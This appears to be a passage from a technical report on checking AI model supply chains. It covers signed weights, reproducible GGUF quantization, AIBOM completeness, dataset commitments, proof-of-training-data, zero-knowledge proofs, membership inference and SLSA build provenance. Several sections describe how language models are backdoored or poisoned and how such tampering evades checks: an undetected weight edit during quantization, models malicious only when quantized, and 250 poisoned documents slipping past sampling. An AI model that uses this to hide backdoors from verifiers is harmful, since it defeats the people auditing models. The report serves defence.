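Quantization is harder to deal with because the original developer often isn't involved. Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Many people who run models at home download quantized files in a format called GGUF, usually from a third party. The developer's signature on the full-precision weights doesn't cover these files. The third party can sign them, but so could someone who added a backdoor during quantization.

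A consumer could get around this by repeating the quantization and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai examined whether this is possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. The original weights and calibration data were obtainable for up to 148 of them. But only one recorded anything about the environment in which the quantization program was built, and its model card gave only partial settings. GGUF has no field for this information.

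Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories using only the information on the model cards, and succeeded with one. They then supplied two missing details: how the compiler had combined certain arithmetic operations, which affects rounding, and which precision the publisher had chosen for each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on a standard x86 processor. So the files are often reproducible, but consumers have to guess or reconstruct details that the publisher could have written down in a few lines.

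When honest attempts to produce the same file give slightly different results, a difference doesn't prove tampering, and an attacker can hide edits among the harmless differences. In one test, Liu and Tsai made small edits to the weights for a single word, which changed a model's completion of "the opposite of hot is" to "hot". None of their statistical tests detected the edits. An exact comparison of digests would have, but it requires everyone to get the same result from the same inputs. One compiler setting achieved this for most of the formats they tested, with no measurable loss of quality, but it was not the default as of September 2026.

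Even an exact match would show only that somebody quantized the model faithfully. Other researchers have built models that behave normally at full precision and maliciously once quantized, and repeating the quantization would reproduce the malicious version.

### CoSAI's three maturity levels

CoSAI describes three stages of adopting model signing. At level 1, basic artifact integrity, the publisher signs the model's contents as a single sealed package. At level 2, signature chaining and lineage, signatures also link a model to its dependencies, such as the base model it was fine-tuned from. At level 3, the publisher adds structured attestations about the model's development and properties, and automated policies evaluate those attestations.

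Level 1 covers only one of the twelve claims that Tan and colleagues list, artifact identity. A consumer who wants to reject models trained on unapproved datasets needs level 3, or at least one of the attestations it adds. The levels therefore reflect the kinds of evidence a publisher supplies more than how secure its models are. A company that signs its weights and protects its training platform well may be at level 1, below a careless competitor whose many attestations put it at level 3.

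Most organisations will receive models from publishers at different levels. CoSAI recommends that a system built for level 3 "gracefully degrade" when a supplier offers only a basic signature. This is practical, but if a gate accepts less evidence whenever less is available, an attacker can delete the attestations that would cause a rejection and present the model as coming from a less advanced supplier. To prevent this, the policy should state in advance which evidence each publisher should provide, so that the gate treats a deleted attestation as missing.

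### How many models are signed

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, by its own account in CoSAI's paper. This shows that a large company can routinely sign all the models it publishes. It was also an easy case, because NVIDIA runs the publishing process and could add a signing step for all models at once.

Hugging Face is much larger, and anybody can upload to it. The available measurements there are old and cover signed commits rather than OMS signatures. A commit is an individual change to a repository, which users can sign with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Only two verified organisations had any such repositories. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite this study and one from 2024 for a rate below 2 per cent. No count of OMS signatures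 on Hugging Face seems to have appeared by early October 2026, so the current rate could be higher, although nothing suggests that most publishers have started to sign.

Signed commits also had a weakness that OMS avoids. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not make its users' public keys available, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display to tell whether a signature was valid, which is little help to someone who doesn't trust the hub.

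For ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found that developers had signed 17.59 per cent of 5.87 billion public code commits. This is only a rough comparison, because the Hugging Face figure is for repositories. Software signing also depends heavily on the platform's rules. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures. The Python registry PyPI made them optional, and few developers used them. Many of those signatures were impossible to verify, and PyPI dropped support in 2023.

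Adoption of signing on model hubs will therefore probably depend on whether the hubs and training tools sign models by default. Sigstore's developers designed their library so that a training framework could sign a model whenever it saves one, or a hub could sign an unsigned model during upload. Signing when the model is saved is better, which fits CoSAI's advice to sign as early as possible.

Requiring the original publisher's signature would currently block nearly every model on Hugging Face. An organisation can still use signing internally: it reviews a model once, signs the approved files with its own key, and configures its servers to load only files with that signature. This protects the model against later changes, but it doesn't establish that the first download was genuine.

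### The two AIBOM formats

A signature file lists the model's files. An AIBOM can also list the datasets, licences and settings used to produce them. A gate needs that information to check most of the training claims. Two formats dominate, and both began as inventories for ordinary software. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces their history.

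SPDX first appeared in 2011 to describe software packages and their licences, and became an ISO standard in 2021. Version 3.0 added profiles for AI models and datasets. The OWASP Foundation, a non-profit organisation for software security, released CycloneDX in 2018, mainly to help companies find vulnerable components. Version 1.5 added fields for model cards and data in 2023, and the standards body Ecma adopted version 1.6 in 2024. Which fields the publisher fills in usually matters more than which of the two formats it uses.

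The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration has defined the minimum elements that every software inventory should contain. But a list of software components doesn't describe a model's training data.

### What the public record contains

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, measured how much of this information public models supply. They started from about 2.9 million model records on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They ran each model through OWASP's AIBOM generator, which collects what it can find in the repository and writes it to a CycloneDX file. They didn't fill any gaps by hand.

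The generator also scores each file out of 100:

```
category score = (fields present / fields in category) × weight
final score    = sum of the category scores × penalty factor
```

The penalty factor lowers the score when important fields are missing. On average the models scored 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The categories differ widely:

| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present |
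|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% |

The average makes the situation look better than it is, because every model receives 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and the file's serial number, that the generator can fill in for any model. Most of the training information a gate would need belongs in the model-card category, where on average four out of five fields are empty.

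Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. Many model cards discuss intended use and training, yet none of the 97,940 files had an entry for either, which suggests that the generator didn't extract these fields. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction logic may have affected the results. The figures for datasets and licences are more informative, because the generator can clearly find these when publishers declare them.

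The next table uses the study's counts to work out what would happen if a gate held every model without a certain field.

| The gate requires | Models that have it | Share of models held |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 27% |
| Dataset | 38,542 | 61% |
| Licence and dataset | 31,520 | 68% |
| Hyperparameters | 24,884 | 75% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 83% |

A rule that every model must name its training data is about the weakest possible condition on data lineage, since it requires no digest, signature or approved source. Yet it would hold for review about 61 per cent of these models, which are the ones people download. A company that applied it to every model would need many reviewers or would soon start granting exceptions. It would be more realistic to apply the rule first to models for sensitive uses, and to ask suppliers for the information before signing a contract.

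### Filled fields and true ones

Erfan and colleagues measured whether a field contains anything, which they warn can overestimate the quality of the documentation. Their clearest example is the description field, which was present in 99.99 per cent of the files but meaningful in only 211, or 0.22 per cent. The rest contained placeholder text.

A dataset field can also be filled in without leading to a dataset. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tried to match 12,514 dataset names declared by model publishers on Hugging Face with actual datasets there, and succeeded for 10,193. A gate that only checks for an entry would accept the other 2,321 names, even though a reviewer might have no way to find the data. Even when a name matches a dataset, the field doesn't establish that the publisher trained the model on that dataset, or that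 it was the only one used.

The same study also examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which allow almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. Of these models, 95.8 per cent lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and a copyright notice. Among the GitHub applications that used such models, 74.2 per cent had both for their own code, so developers evidently know how to include them. Jewitt and colleagues argue that without these documents it is legally uncertain whether users have the permission stated on the label.

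A consumer can easily turn this into a stricter condition by having a program search the repository for the licence text. But a gate with that condition would hold back nearly all of these permissively labelled models, while a gate that only reads the licence field would let them all through.

A high completeness score also doesn't mean anyone can verify the model. Erfan and colleagues found that 269 models shared the top score of 68.7, and that many were quantized copies in GGUF, the format in which Liu and Tsai found no usable record of the build environment. AIBOMs that a tool writes and signs during training can contain better evidence, because the tool can hash the datasets as the training run reads them.

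## Which claims about training data can be checked?

A tool that hashes each dataset as a training run reads it produces good evidence about those datasets. Customers who ask whether the training data was acceptable usually want to know more. Their question combines five claims, and a publisher can be right about one and wrong about the other four.

Suppose Example Labs releases its summarisation model with an attestation that lists a single dataset, court-opinions-2025. A customer could read all five claims into it:

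| Claim | What somebody can check | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The run used these datasets | Whether the listed digests belong to approved datasets; with more effort, whether training on them produces these weights | Gate rejects a model that lists an unapproved dataset |
| The run used nothing else | What the training job was able to read | Platform lets the job read only the listed storage |
| Nobody altered the data | Whether the data still has the digest that somebody recorded earlier | Job refuses to start if the digests differ |
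| The data is lawful to use | Whether every record has a source and a licence | Gate holds a model without licence records and rejects one that lists a recalled dataset |
| The data is free of poisoning | Whether a scan or a sample contains anything suspicious | Few people can write to the dataset; gate rejects recalled datasets |

The approved-dataset list is the easiest control to set up, but it works only for models with a declared dataset, and most of the popular models on Hugging Face don't have one. It also tests only what the publisher declares.

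A digest can reveal only changes made after it was computed. *Atlas* warns that a malicious training service could poison the data while preparing it for training. If the publisher first hashes the data after that, every later check will confirm that the poisoned version is intact. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal to hash training data so that nobody could later claim to have used different data, has the same limit. It guarantees only that the training used the data provided. Publishers should therefore hash the data when they collect it and again after each processing step.

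### Licences and recalls

A gate can check licence records, but a lawyer has to decide whether the terms permit the training. The AIBOM schema by Radanliev and colleagues can help, since it has a field for the source datasets and their access conditions.

The gate is more useful once somebody has made that decision. Suppose the supplier of court-opinions-2025 finds sealed documents in it and withdraws it. The customer adds the dataset's digest to a list of recalled datasets, and the gate rejects every new model whose attestation includes that digest. Searching the stored attestations also finds affected models already in use, including models that other teams fine-tuned from them, provided each fine-tuned model's attestation lists its base model.

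This can easily fail if the publisher changed the data before training. If Example Labs had removed duplicates from the court opinions, the cleaned dataset would have a new digest, and the recall would miss it. The attestation therefore needs to name both the original dataset and the processed one. *Atlas* requires a signed record of every transformation, which would link the two.

### Committing to a dataset

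Publishers often don't want to hand over their training data, and few auditors want to receive ten million records. A commitment helps with both problems. The publisher releases a short string computed from the whole dataset. The publisher then can't change any record without changing the string, but can reveal individual records and prove they belong to the dataset.

The usual method is a Merkle tree, which Sigstore's public log also uses. Here is one for four records, where H is a hash function such as SHA-256:

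```
h1 = H(record 1)    h2 = H(record 2)    h3 = H(record 3)    h4 = H(record 4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)     h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The root is the commitment. To prove that record 3 belongs to the dataset, the publisher reveals the record, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12, and compares the result with the root.

Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for 1,048,576 (2^20) records has 20 hashes. With SHA-256, these take up 640 bytes, while a list of every record's digest would take up about 34 megabytes.

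*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* hashes each record together with its source, its licence and the digest of the code that processed it, so nobody can change a licence label later without detection. The paper also recommends publishing the root hash before training starts, along with digests of the starting model and the training rules. Otherwise a publisher could train on any data, then assemble a more acceptable dataset and claim to have used that.

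An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a record is present but not that one is absent. If the publisher sorts the records by digest and an auditor has confirmed the sorting, two neighbouring entries show that no record has a digest between theirs. An author could use this to confirm that a certain text is not in the dataset. However, the check would miss a copy that differs by one character, because its digest would be different, and the publisher may also have trained on datasets that it never committed to.

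### What a random sample can catch

Once the publisher has committed, an auditor can choose positions at random and ask for those records with their proofs. The order matters, because a publisher that knew the positions in advance could put clean records there. If a share f of the records is faulty and the auditor checks n of them, the probability of finding at least one faulty record is:

```
P = 1 − (1 − f)^n
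```

The table applies this to two kinds of fault.

| Records checked | Fault in 0.1% of all records | Fault in 250 of 10 million records |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 7.2% |
| 120,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

Sampling works well for widespread problems, such as a batch of records with the wrong licence, but finding rare ones takes many more checks. The formula also holds only if the auditor recognises every faulty record. If reviewers miss half of them, 120,000 checks have only about a 78 per cent chance of finding the rare fault.

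No sample, however large, can contain data that the publisher left out of the commitment.

### Poisoned records

Poisoning means adding or changing training records so that the model misbehaves, often only when a certain phrase appears in its input. Experiments in 2025 suggested that a few hundred poisoned documents can implant a simple backdoor, and that this number grows little as the training set gets larger. An attack with 250 poisoned records, as in the table, is therefore realistic, and a sample of 1,000 records would almost certainly miss it.

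An auditor can improve the odds by sampling some sources more heavily than others. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from a single website that contributed 100,000 records. A sample of 1,000 records from that website would have about a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the publisher kept track of where each record came from and the auditor suspects the right source. The auditor must also notice that something is wrong with the document, which may look harmless to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

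Testing the finished model isn't a reliable substitute. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* says tests are highly unlikely to reveal the effects of carefully made poisoned data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors may require validation designed for the model's task.

So no check can confirm that training data is clean. An organisation can enforce limits on who may add records, which sources need a review before use, and how quickly a model stops running once somebody discovers poisoned data in its training set.

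### Replaying parts of a training run

These checks all concern the dataset, and none of them shows that the publisher trained the model on it. Repeating the training is the most obvious test, but it takes as much compute as the original run, and small variations in the hardware prevent two runs from ending with exactly the same weights.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper test, which they call proof-of-training-data. The publisher gives the auditor a transcript of the run with the data in the order of training, the settings, and the checkpoints saved along the way. The auditor can then pick a segment between two checkpoints, repeat only that part, and measure how far the result is from the checkpoint the publisher reported:

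```
error = distance(repeated checkpoint, reported checkpoint)
        / average distance that the two moved from the previous checkpoint
```

A small error means the reported data could have produced the reported change in the weights. Replaying segments still takes a lot of compute, so an auditor can replay only a few.

For the others, Choi and colleagues use the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The auditor computes:

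```
memorisation of a record = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record
```

In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters, average memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint directly after that segment and then faded. If the publisher invented a checkpoint, this peak would be missing.

The same effect gives an upper limit on how much of the listed data the publisher skipped. The auditor ranks the held-out records by how much their memorisation rose during the segment and finds the threshold below which the lowest 10 per cent fall. Skipped records should behave like held-out ones, so about 10 per cent of them should also fall below that threshold. If only 2 per cent of all the listed records do, the publisher skipped at most about a fifth of them.

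A dishonest publisher could still work backwards from the finished model by choosing starting weights close to the final ones, or by making up data that moves the weights toward them. The protocol makes this harder by having the publisher commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

The checks can use as little as 1.3 per cent of the original training compute, but the auditor has to see both the data and the weights. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the method is provably secure, and they acknowledge that any check using so little compute will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few records. A publisher could therefore pass while hiding 250 poisoned documents or one small, unlicensed collection.

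### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to show an auditor the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes how this would work for LoRA, a common way of training an adapter while the base model's weights stay fixed. The publisher first commits to the dataset, the base model and the training program. For every training step, it then proves that:

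1. the records in this step belong to the committed dataset,
2. the program computed the loss and the resulting changes correctly, within a stated tolerance for rounding,
3. the step began with the weights that the previous step ended with.

The system combines all the step proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can verify in under 0.2 seconds. The verifier can either use a public random seed to recompute which records each step used, or accept a proof that hides which records were used. The publisher can also prove that it kept to a quota, such as a limit of 5 per cent on medical records, without revealing any of those records.

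The paper reports that each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice that size. One of its datasets has 200,000 examples, so a single pass at 64 examples per step takes 3,125 steps. Proving those steps one after another would take nearly 15 hours for the small adapter. The proof-friendly arithmetic also made the model 2 to 3 per cent worse at predicting text on the usual measure.

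These figures deserve some caution because the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, which heavily affects the cost, and its reference list gives wrong author names for several earlier papers.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer times for models that it names. It measured one step on a single example with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. The proof took between 122 and 249 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, and the commitments it relies on took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than 4 seconds. If every step took the same time, proving 10,000 such steps would take about 32 days for the smallest model and 93 days for the slowest one. Several processors could share the work, but few companies would do this for every release.

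Training a whole model this way is further off. With current techniques, proving every backward pass (the part of a training step that calculates how to change each weight) is impractical at the scale of a language model, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Kaizen, one of the earlier systems the paper compares, needed about 15 minutes per step for an image model with only 10 million parameters.

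Their own system avoids the problem by leaving training out of the proof. The publisher commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some test texts, and the publisher proves how well the committed model predicts them. The costs of all these systems are hard to compare directly because they prove different things:

| System | Largest model | What the proof covers | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
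| Kaizen | 10 million parameters | One full training step | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments |
| *zkLoRA* | 13 billion | One adapter training step on one example | 249 s, plus 554 s for commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Not stated | A complete adapter training run | 16.8 to 31.2 s per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | One evaluation of the finished model | 131 s, plus roughly half an hour once per model |

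*zkLLMPoT* gets its times by adding up measurements of separate components on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer. More importantly, the proof doesn't involve the training data. It could support a claim that a model performs well on legal texts, but not that the publisher trained it on licensed ones.

*ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's individual answers to committed metadata about a dataset. A customer could use this to check, without seeing the records, that an answer came from a model associated with an approved dataset, but the metadata could still describe those records incorrectly.

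### Showing that nothing else was used

A complete zero-knowledge proof of a fine-tuning run is strong evidence that the publisher used no other data in that run. Additional records would have changed the weights, and the chain of steps would no longer end at the released model. But the chain starts at the base model, so the proof doesn't cover the base model's training data, which is nearly all the data that influenced most language models.

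Data outside the committed records can also influence a model. Many teams fine-tune on answers written by another language model, so that model's training data may influence the model they are tuning. The commitment would cover the answers but not that training data.

A company can already confine the training job to the listed storage, with no network connection, which takes fewer resources than a proof. The customer then has to trust the platform's operator, though less so if the hardware signs a statement about the job. This control is also useful inside a company that trusts its own staff, because it stops someone from adding an unapproved dataset by mistake.

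Some proposals go further and try to account for all the computing power a developer has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design called FlexHEG, which would put an additional processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. The processor would record the amount of computation and the hashes of the training data. If the declared runs accounted for everything the chips had done, the developer could show that it had done no other training on them.

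Even if somebody builds this, it would catch large omissions more reliably than small ones. A secret dataset that doubles the length of a run would be obvious in the records. Adding 250 documents of average length to a dataset of 10 million would increase the computation by only about 0.0025 per cent, which could easily fall within the measurement error. The accounting would also cover only the chips that have the extra processor.

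### Finding an undeclared base model

Some checks work without the publisher's cooperation, including one for the largest possible omission, an undisclosed base model. If Example Labs claims to have trained its model from scratch on court opinions but actually fine-tuned another company's model, its attestation leaves out all the data used to train the other company's model.

When both models' weights are public, an investigator can compare them, because ordinary fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights much closer to the original's than an unrelated model's are. When only the answers are available, the investigator can send both models the same prompts and measure how often they agree. Even unrelated models will agree on many prompts if they are competent, so the investigator needs to measure their rate of agreement too. For instance, if two models give the same next word for 70 per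 cent of the prompts and unrelated pairs do so for 45 to 50 per cent, one model probably derives from the other, or both derive from a third.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* cites 2025 work on such tests by Nikolić, Baluta and colleagues, and considers them weaker than cryptographic evidence because they show only what is plausible. This seems right, since a model trained on another model's answers may resemble it without sharing any weights, and heavy further training may hide a real connection. A gate could reasonably hold a model for review if the test result contradicts the declared base model, but it shouldn't treat a clean result as proof that the publisher trained from scratch.

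### Can anyone prove that a text was in the training set?

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. A simple version measures the model's loss on the text, since models tend to predict texts better after training on them. Authors and news publishers would like to use such tests as evidence, which has led to a dispute over how much the tests can prove.

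*Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model was trained on your data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that, to show a positive result is unlikely to be a false alarm, an accuser needs to know how the same model would behave if it had never seen the text. That requires training a second model without the text. Nobody outside the company can do this, and for a large model even the company would rarely pay for it. Without that comparison, a low loss could mean only that the text is easy to predict.

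A positive result also may not show whose record, or which copy of a text, was in the training data. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) discusses an attacker who wants to know if her neighbour Neil's record was in a training set. Unless the data covers the whole population, a matching record could belong to somebody else with the same characteristics, so a publisher can plausibly deny that it was Neil's. Similarly, a model that knows a newspaper article well may have learned it from the newspaper's website, a licensed archive or a blog that quoted it at length, and the source matters in deciding whether the use was lawful.

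*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic and limits the share of wrong entries in a list of suspected training texts. An ordinary false-positive rate can mislead, because a newspaper that tests 10,000 articles at a rate of 1 per cent should expect about 100 false matches even if the model saw none of them. If the share of errors in the list is limited to 5 per cent instead, a list of 200 articles would contain at most 10 wrong ones on average. That could be good evidence that a company used the newspaper's archive, but it's weaker evidence about any single article because it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

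The newest results mostly support sceptics who doubt that anyone can show whether a model was trained on a particular text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open language model, under controlled conditions. Training on a text had a measurable effect, but for most kinds of text, the tests made too many errors at any useful threshold to support an accusation about an individual document. Short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easier to identify when comparable posts from outside the training set were available. Tests that didn't use a second model for comparison did little better than chance when texts inside and outside the training set were equally hard to predict.

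Works became testable when they appeared four to eight times in the data. The evidence also survived the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, with 89 per cent of the effect remaining. The study didn't test attacks that use a model's internal activations or additional queries, so better methods may exist. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026), for example, claims to correctly identify over 25 per cent more training examples than strong earlier attacks when false accusations have to be rare, although its method is for machine-learning models in general.

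A negative result proves even less. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, states that a negative result doesn't prove an example was absent from training, and that such audits don't reveal the complete training set. A model's publisher therefore can't use a failed attack to show that it left a book out of the training data.

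A cooperative publisher could at least make the test fairer. Using a system like Liang and colleagues', it could commit to its weights, let an author name a text, and prove the model's exact loss on that text without revealing the weights. The author would know the number is genuine, but would still have to work out whether it shows that the model was trained on the text.

Data owners are in a better position if they plan ahead. Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound for canaries, which are random strings that an owner puts into a text before publishing it. Suppose the owner generates 1,000 such strings, publishes one chosen at random, and keeps the others secret. A model that wasn't trained on the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting it better than all the others, and calculating this probability doesn't require training a second model. A supplier could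 put canaries into every dataset it sells, preferably repeating each one several times, given the results for OLMo 2, and then test for them in models whose attestations don't list the dataset.

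## Which claims about code and the build environment can be checked?

A customer can't tell from a complete list of training data which program processed the data or which machine it ran on. Example Labs could name an approved dataset and an approved code repository, then train the model with a modified script on an engineer's workstation. To rule this out, somebody other than the engineer has to record what ran. Build services already do this for ordinary software, and SLSA specifies how. SLSA applies to any kind of file, so a training service can follow it too, but it leaves out several things that matter for models.

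### The build levels

SLSA treats a build as a job that a tenant, here the training team, runs on a build platform. The tenant requests the job and passes parameters, such as which repository to use. The platform's control plane, which the tenant can't modify, fetches the first inputs, sets up an environment and starts the job. The tenant's code can do anything inside that environment, including download more files. From Level 2 upwards, the control plane also produces the provenance, which is the record of how the build ran, so the training team doesn't write it.

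| Build level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Provenance exists and names the output by digest, but may be unsigned and incomplete | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the provenance | Changes after the build |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the tenant's code | Changes during the build by other tenants, insiders on the project or people with stolen passwords |

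Under SLSA, anyone can forge provenance at Level 1. Forging it at Level 2 takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one, and this level is mainly meant to deter people who could lose their job or face legal trouble. At Level 3, an attacker has to find and exploit a vulnerability in the platform.

The isolation rules at Level 3 require that every job start in a fresh environment, that two jobs on the same machine can't alter each other's memory, and that no job can plant false entries in a cache that another job uses. The cache rule matters for training because teams often store a preprocessed copy of their dataset to save time. An attacker who changed that copy would change what the model learns without changing the original dataset's digest.

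Version 1.2 of SLSA, the current version, adds a Source Track for the code itself. SLSA (2025) released the second candidate for comment in November 2025, and the final version is unchanged from it. Level 2 of the track covers the history of each revision, and Level 3 covers whether the repository continuously enforced its owner's rules. If those rules require review by a second person, the track provides evidence that code was reviewed, which a build record can't. For example, when an attacker took over the PHP project's code server and added two malicious commits, an uncompromised build service would have recorded those commits correctly.

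Each SLSA level describes a single build, so a fine-tuned model can reach Build Level 3 even if its base model has no provenance. SLSA defines levels this way because otherwise nobody could reach a level until every upstream supplier had reached it.

### Comparing the record with expectations

Here is an invented and shortened provenance document for the summarisation model from Example Labs, using the field layout that SLSA defines:

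```
subject:                legal-summary.safetensors
                        sha256 = 9f2c...41ab
predicate type:         SLSA provenance, version 1
build type:             fine-tuning job, version 2
external parameters:    repository = example-labs/legal-summary, branch main
                        settings file = configs/summary.yaml
internal parameters:    machine pool = gpu-7
resolved dependencies:  commit 4d1e...
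                        container image, sha256 = c8a1...5e30
                        court-opinions-2025, sha256 = 07be...d35c
builder:                Example Cloud training service
```

The tenant chooses the external parameters, and the platform sets the internal ones. The resolved dependencies are the exact files that the job fetched. The branch name "main" points to different code every week, but the commit listed under dependencies identifies the code it pointed to when the job fetched it. The build type defines how a verifier should interpret the parameters.

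After checking the signature and the digest, a verifier looks up the builder in a list that the consumer drew up in advance. The list gives the highest level up to which the consumer trusts each builder, so a platform that claims Level 3 may count only as Level 2. The verifier then compares four fields with what it expects for this model:

| Field | Expected value | Attack it would catch |
|---|---|---|
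| Builder | Example Cloud training service | Running the right code on an unapproved machine |
| Source repository | example-labs/legal-summary | Training from a modified copy of the code |
| Build type | Fine-tuning job, version 2 | Making the verifier misread the parameters |
| External parameters | Branch main, the usual settings file and nothing else | Adding an option that changes the result |

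SLSA recommends that verifiers reject any external parameter they don't recognise. An attacker who can start training jobs but can't change the repository might add a parameter such as "extra data = my-folder". The builder, repository and commit would all be correct, so only the unexpected parameter would reveal the attack.

Training jobs often have dozens of options, and if a team passes all of them as parameters, nobody can say in advance what the correct record looks like. SLSA recommends putting long lists of build commands in a file in the repository and passing only a reference to it, and this works for training options too. A reviewer can then read the learning rate and batch size in the settings file at the recorded commit. If the publisher is willing to show the file, this makes hyperparameters easier to check than they would be with the hashed entries that Tan and colleagues seem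 to have in mind.

The publisher can announce the expectations over an authenticated channel, or the consumer can accept the first version of a model and raise an alarm if a later version comes from a different builder or repository. The alarm would catch an attacker who takes over the publisher's account between versions 2 and 3, but it would not help if version 1 was already malicious.

### What Build Level 3 leaves out

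For models, the largest gap is in the list of dependencies. Even at Level 3, a platform only has to make its best effort to list them all. In a fine-tuning job, the datasets and the base model are dependencies, so a record can meet Level 3 and still omit a dataset. SLSA's first draft had a Level 4 that required a complete list, fixed versions of every input, no outside inputs and a reproducible result. Version 1.0 dropped Level 4, though SLSA may bring some of it back. For now, customers who care about training data have to put these requirements into their own policies.

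Level 3 also doesn't restrict what the tenant's code does. A script could download a finished model, ignore the court opinions and save the download as legal-summary.safetensors. The platform would sign accurate provenance for that file, naming the commit that contains the script. To rule this out, somebody has to read the code at that commit, and the platform has to block downloads.

Another gap arises because many teams start their training jobs from a hosted service such as GitHub Actions but run them on their own GPU machines. Level 3 explicitly allows a build to hand work to a machine outside the platform's control. If the hosted service writes the provenance, the record can show that the service started the job, but not what happened on the GPU machine. If the GPU machine writes the provenance, that machine must meet SLSA's requirements itself, however secure the hosted service is.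 A consumer who accepts "GitHub Actions" as a builder may therefore be trusting a machine that the publisher controls.

SLSA also doesn't cover a compromise of the platform itself, for example by a malicious administrator. This exclusion makes sense for a small company that uses a large cloud provider. But a large AI developer often trains on its own cluster, so it is both the platform's operator and its user. Its Level 3 provenance protects well against a rogue engineer on the training team, and helps customers who trust the company but worry about its security. However, it can't settle a dispute about whether the company is telling the truth.

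### Checking the build environment

SLSA's *Build Environment track* is meant to reduce how much a consumer has to trust the platform, by producing evidence about the environment in which a job ran. That environment starts from an image, which is a template containing an operating system, packages and a build agent, the small program that receives and starts the tenant's job. The image usually runs as a virtual machine under a hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer among several tenants.

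| Level | What somebody checks | Trust root | What still needs trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: signed image | The image has valid provenance | The image's signed provenance | The entire platform, including the cloud provider beneath it |
| L2: measured boot | The environment started from this image in the expected state | The cloud provider's host interface, usually the hypervisor | The cloud provider, the control plane, the build agent and the software in the image |
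| L3: hardware attestation | The environment also ran on the expected host, according to a statement signed by the hardware | The hardware | The chips and their maker, the control plane, the build agent and the software in the image |

Level 1 protects the image on its way from its producer to the platform. It can't detect a change between the check and the moment the environment starts, which is the purpose of Level 2. At Level 2 the machine measures itself as it boots, meaning that it hashes each component before starting it. The usual method adds each hash to a protected register:

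```
register = 0
for each component, in starting order:
    register = H(register, H(component))
```

The register's final value depends on every component and on their order. A program that starts later can add to the register but can't restore an earlier value, so a malicious bootloader can't erase its own measurement. The image's producer publishes signed reference values for the bootloader, the operating system kernel, the build agent and the file system. The platform compares the measurements with these values before it sends the environment any work.

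At Level 2, the register is part of a virtual security chip that the hypervisor simulates, so whoever controls the hypervisor can make the register return any value. Level 3 therefore relies on physical hardware, in practice a trusted execution environment (TEE) such as AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and detects outside changes to it, so even the cloud provider's administrators can't read the training data or edit the weights through the hypervisor.

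A TEE can convince somebody far away that it is genuine through remote attestation:

1. The verifier sends a random number.
2. The processor signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the random number and the measurements of the loaded software.
3. The verifier checks that the chip maker has certified the signing key, and that the random number is the one it sent. An old quote from a clean machine would contain a different number.
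4. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values and releases the job, or the key to the encrypted training data, only if they match.

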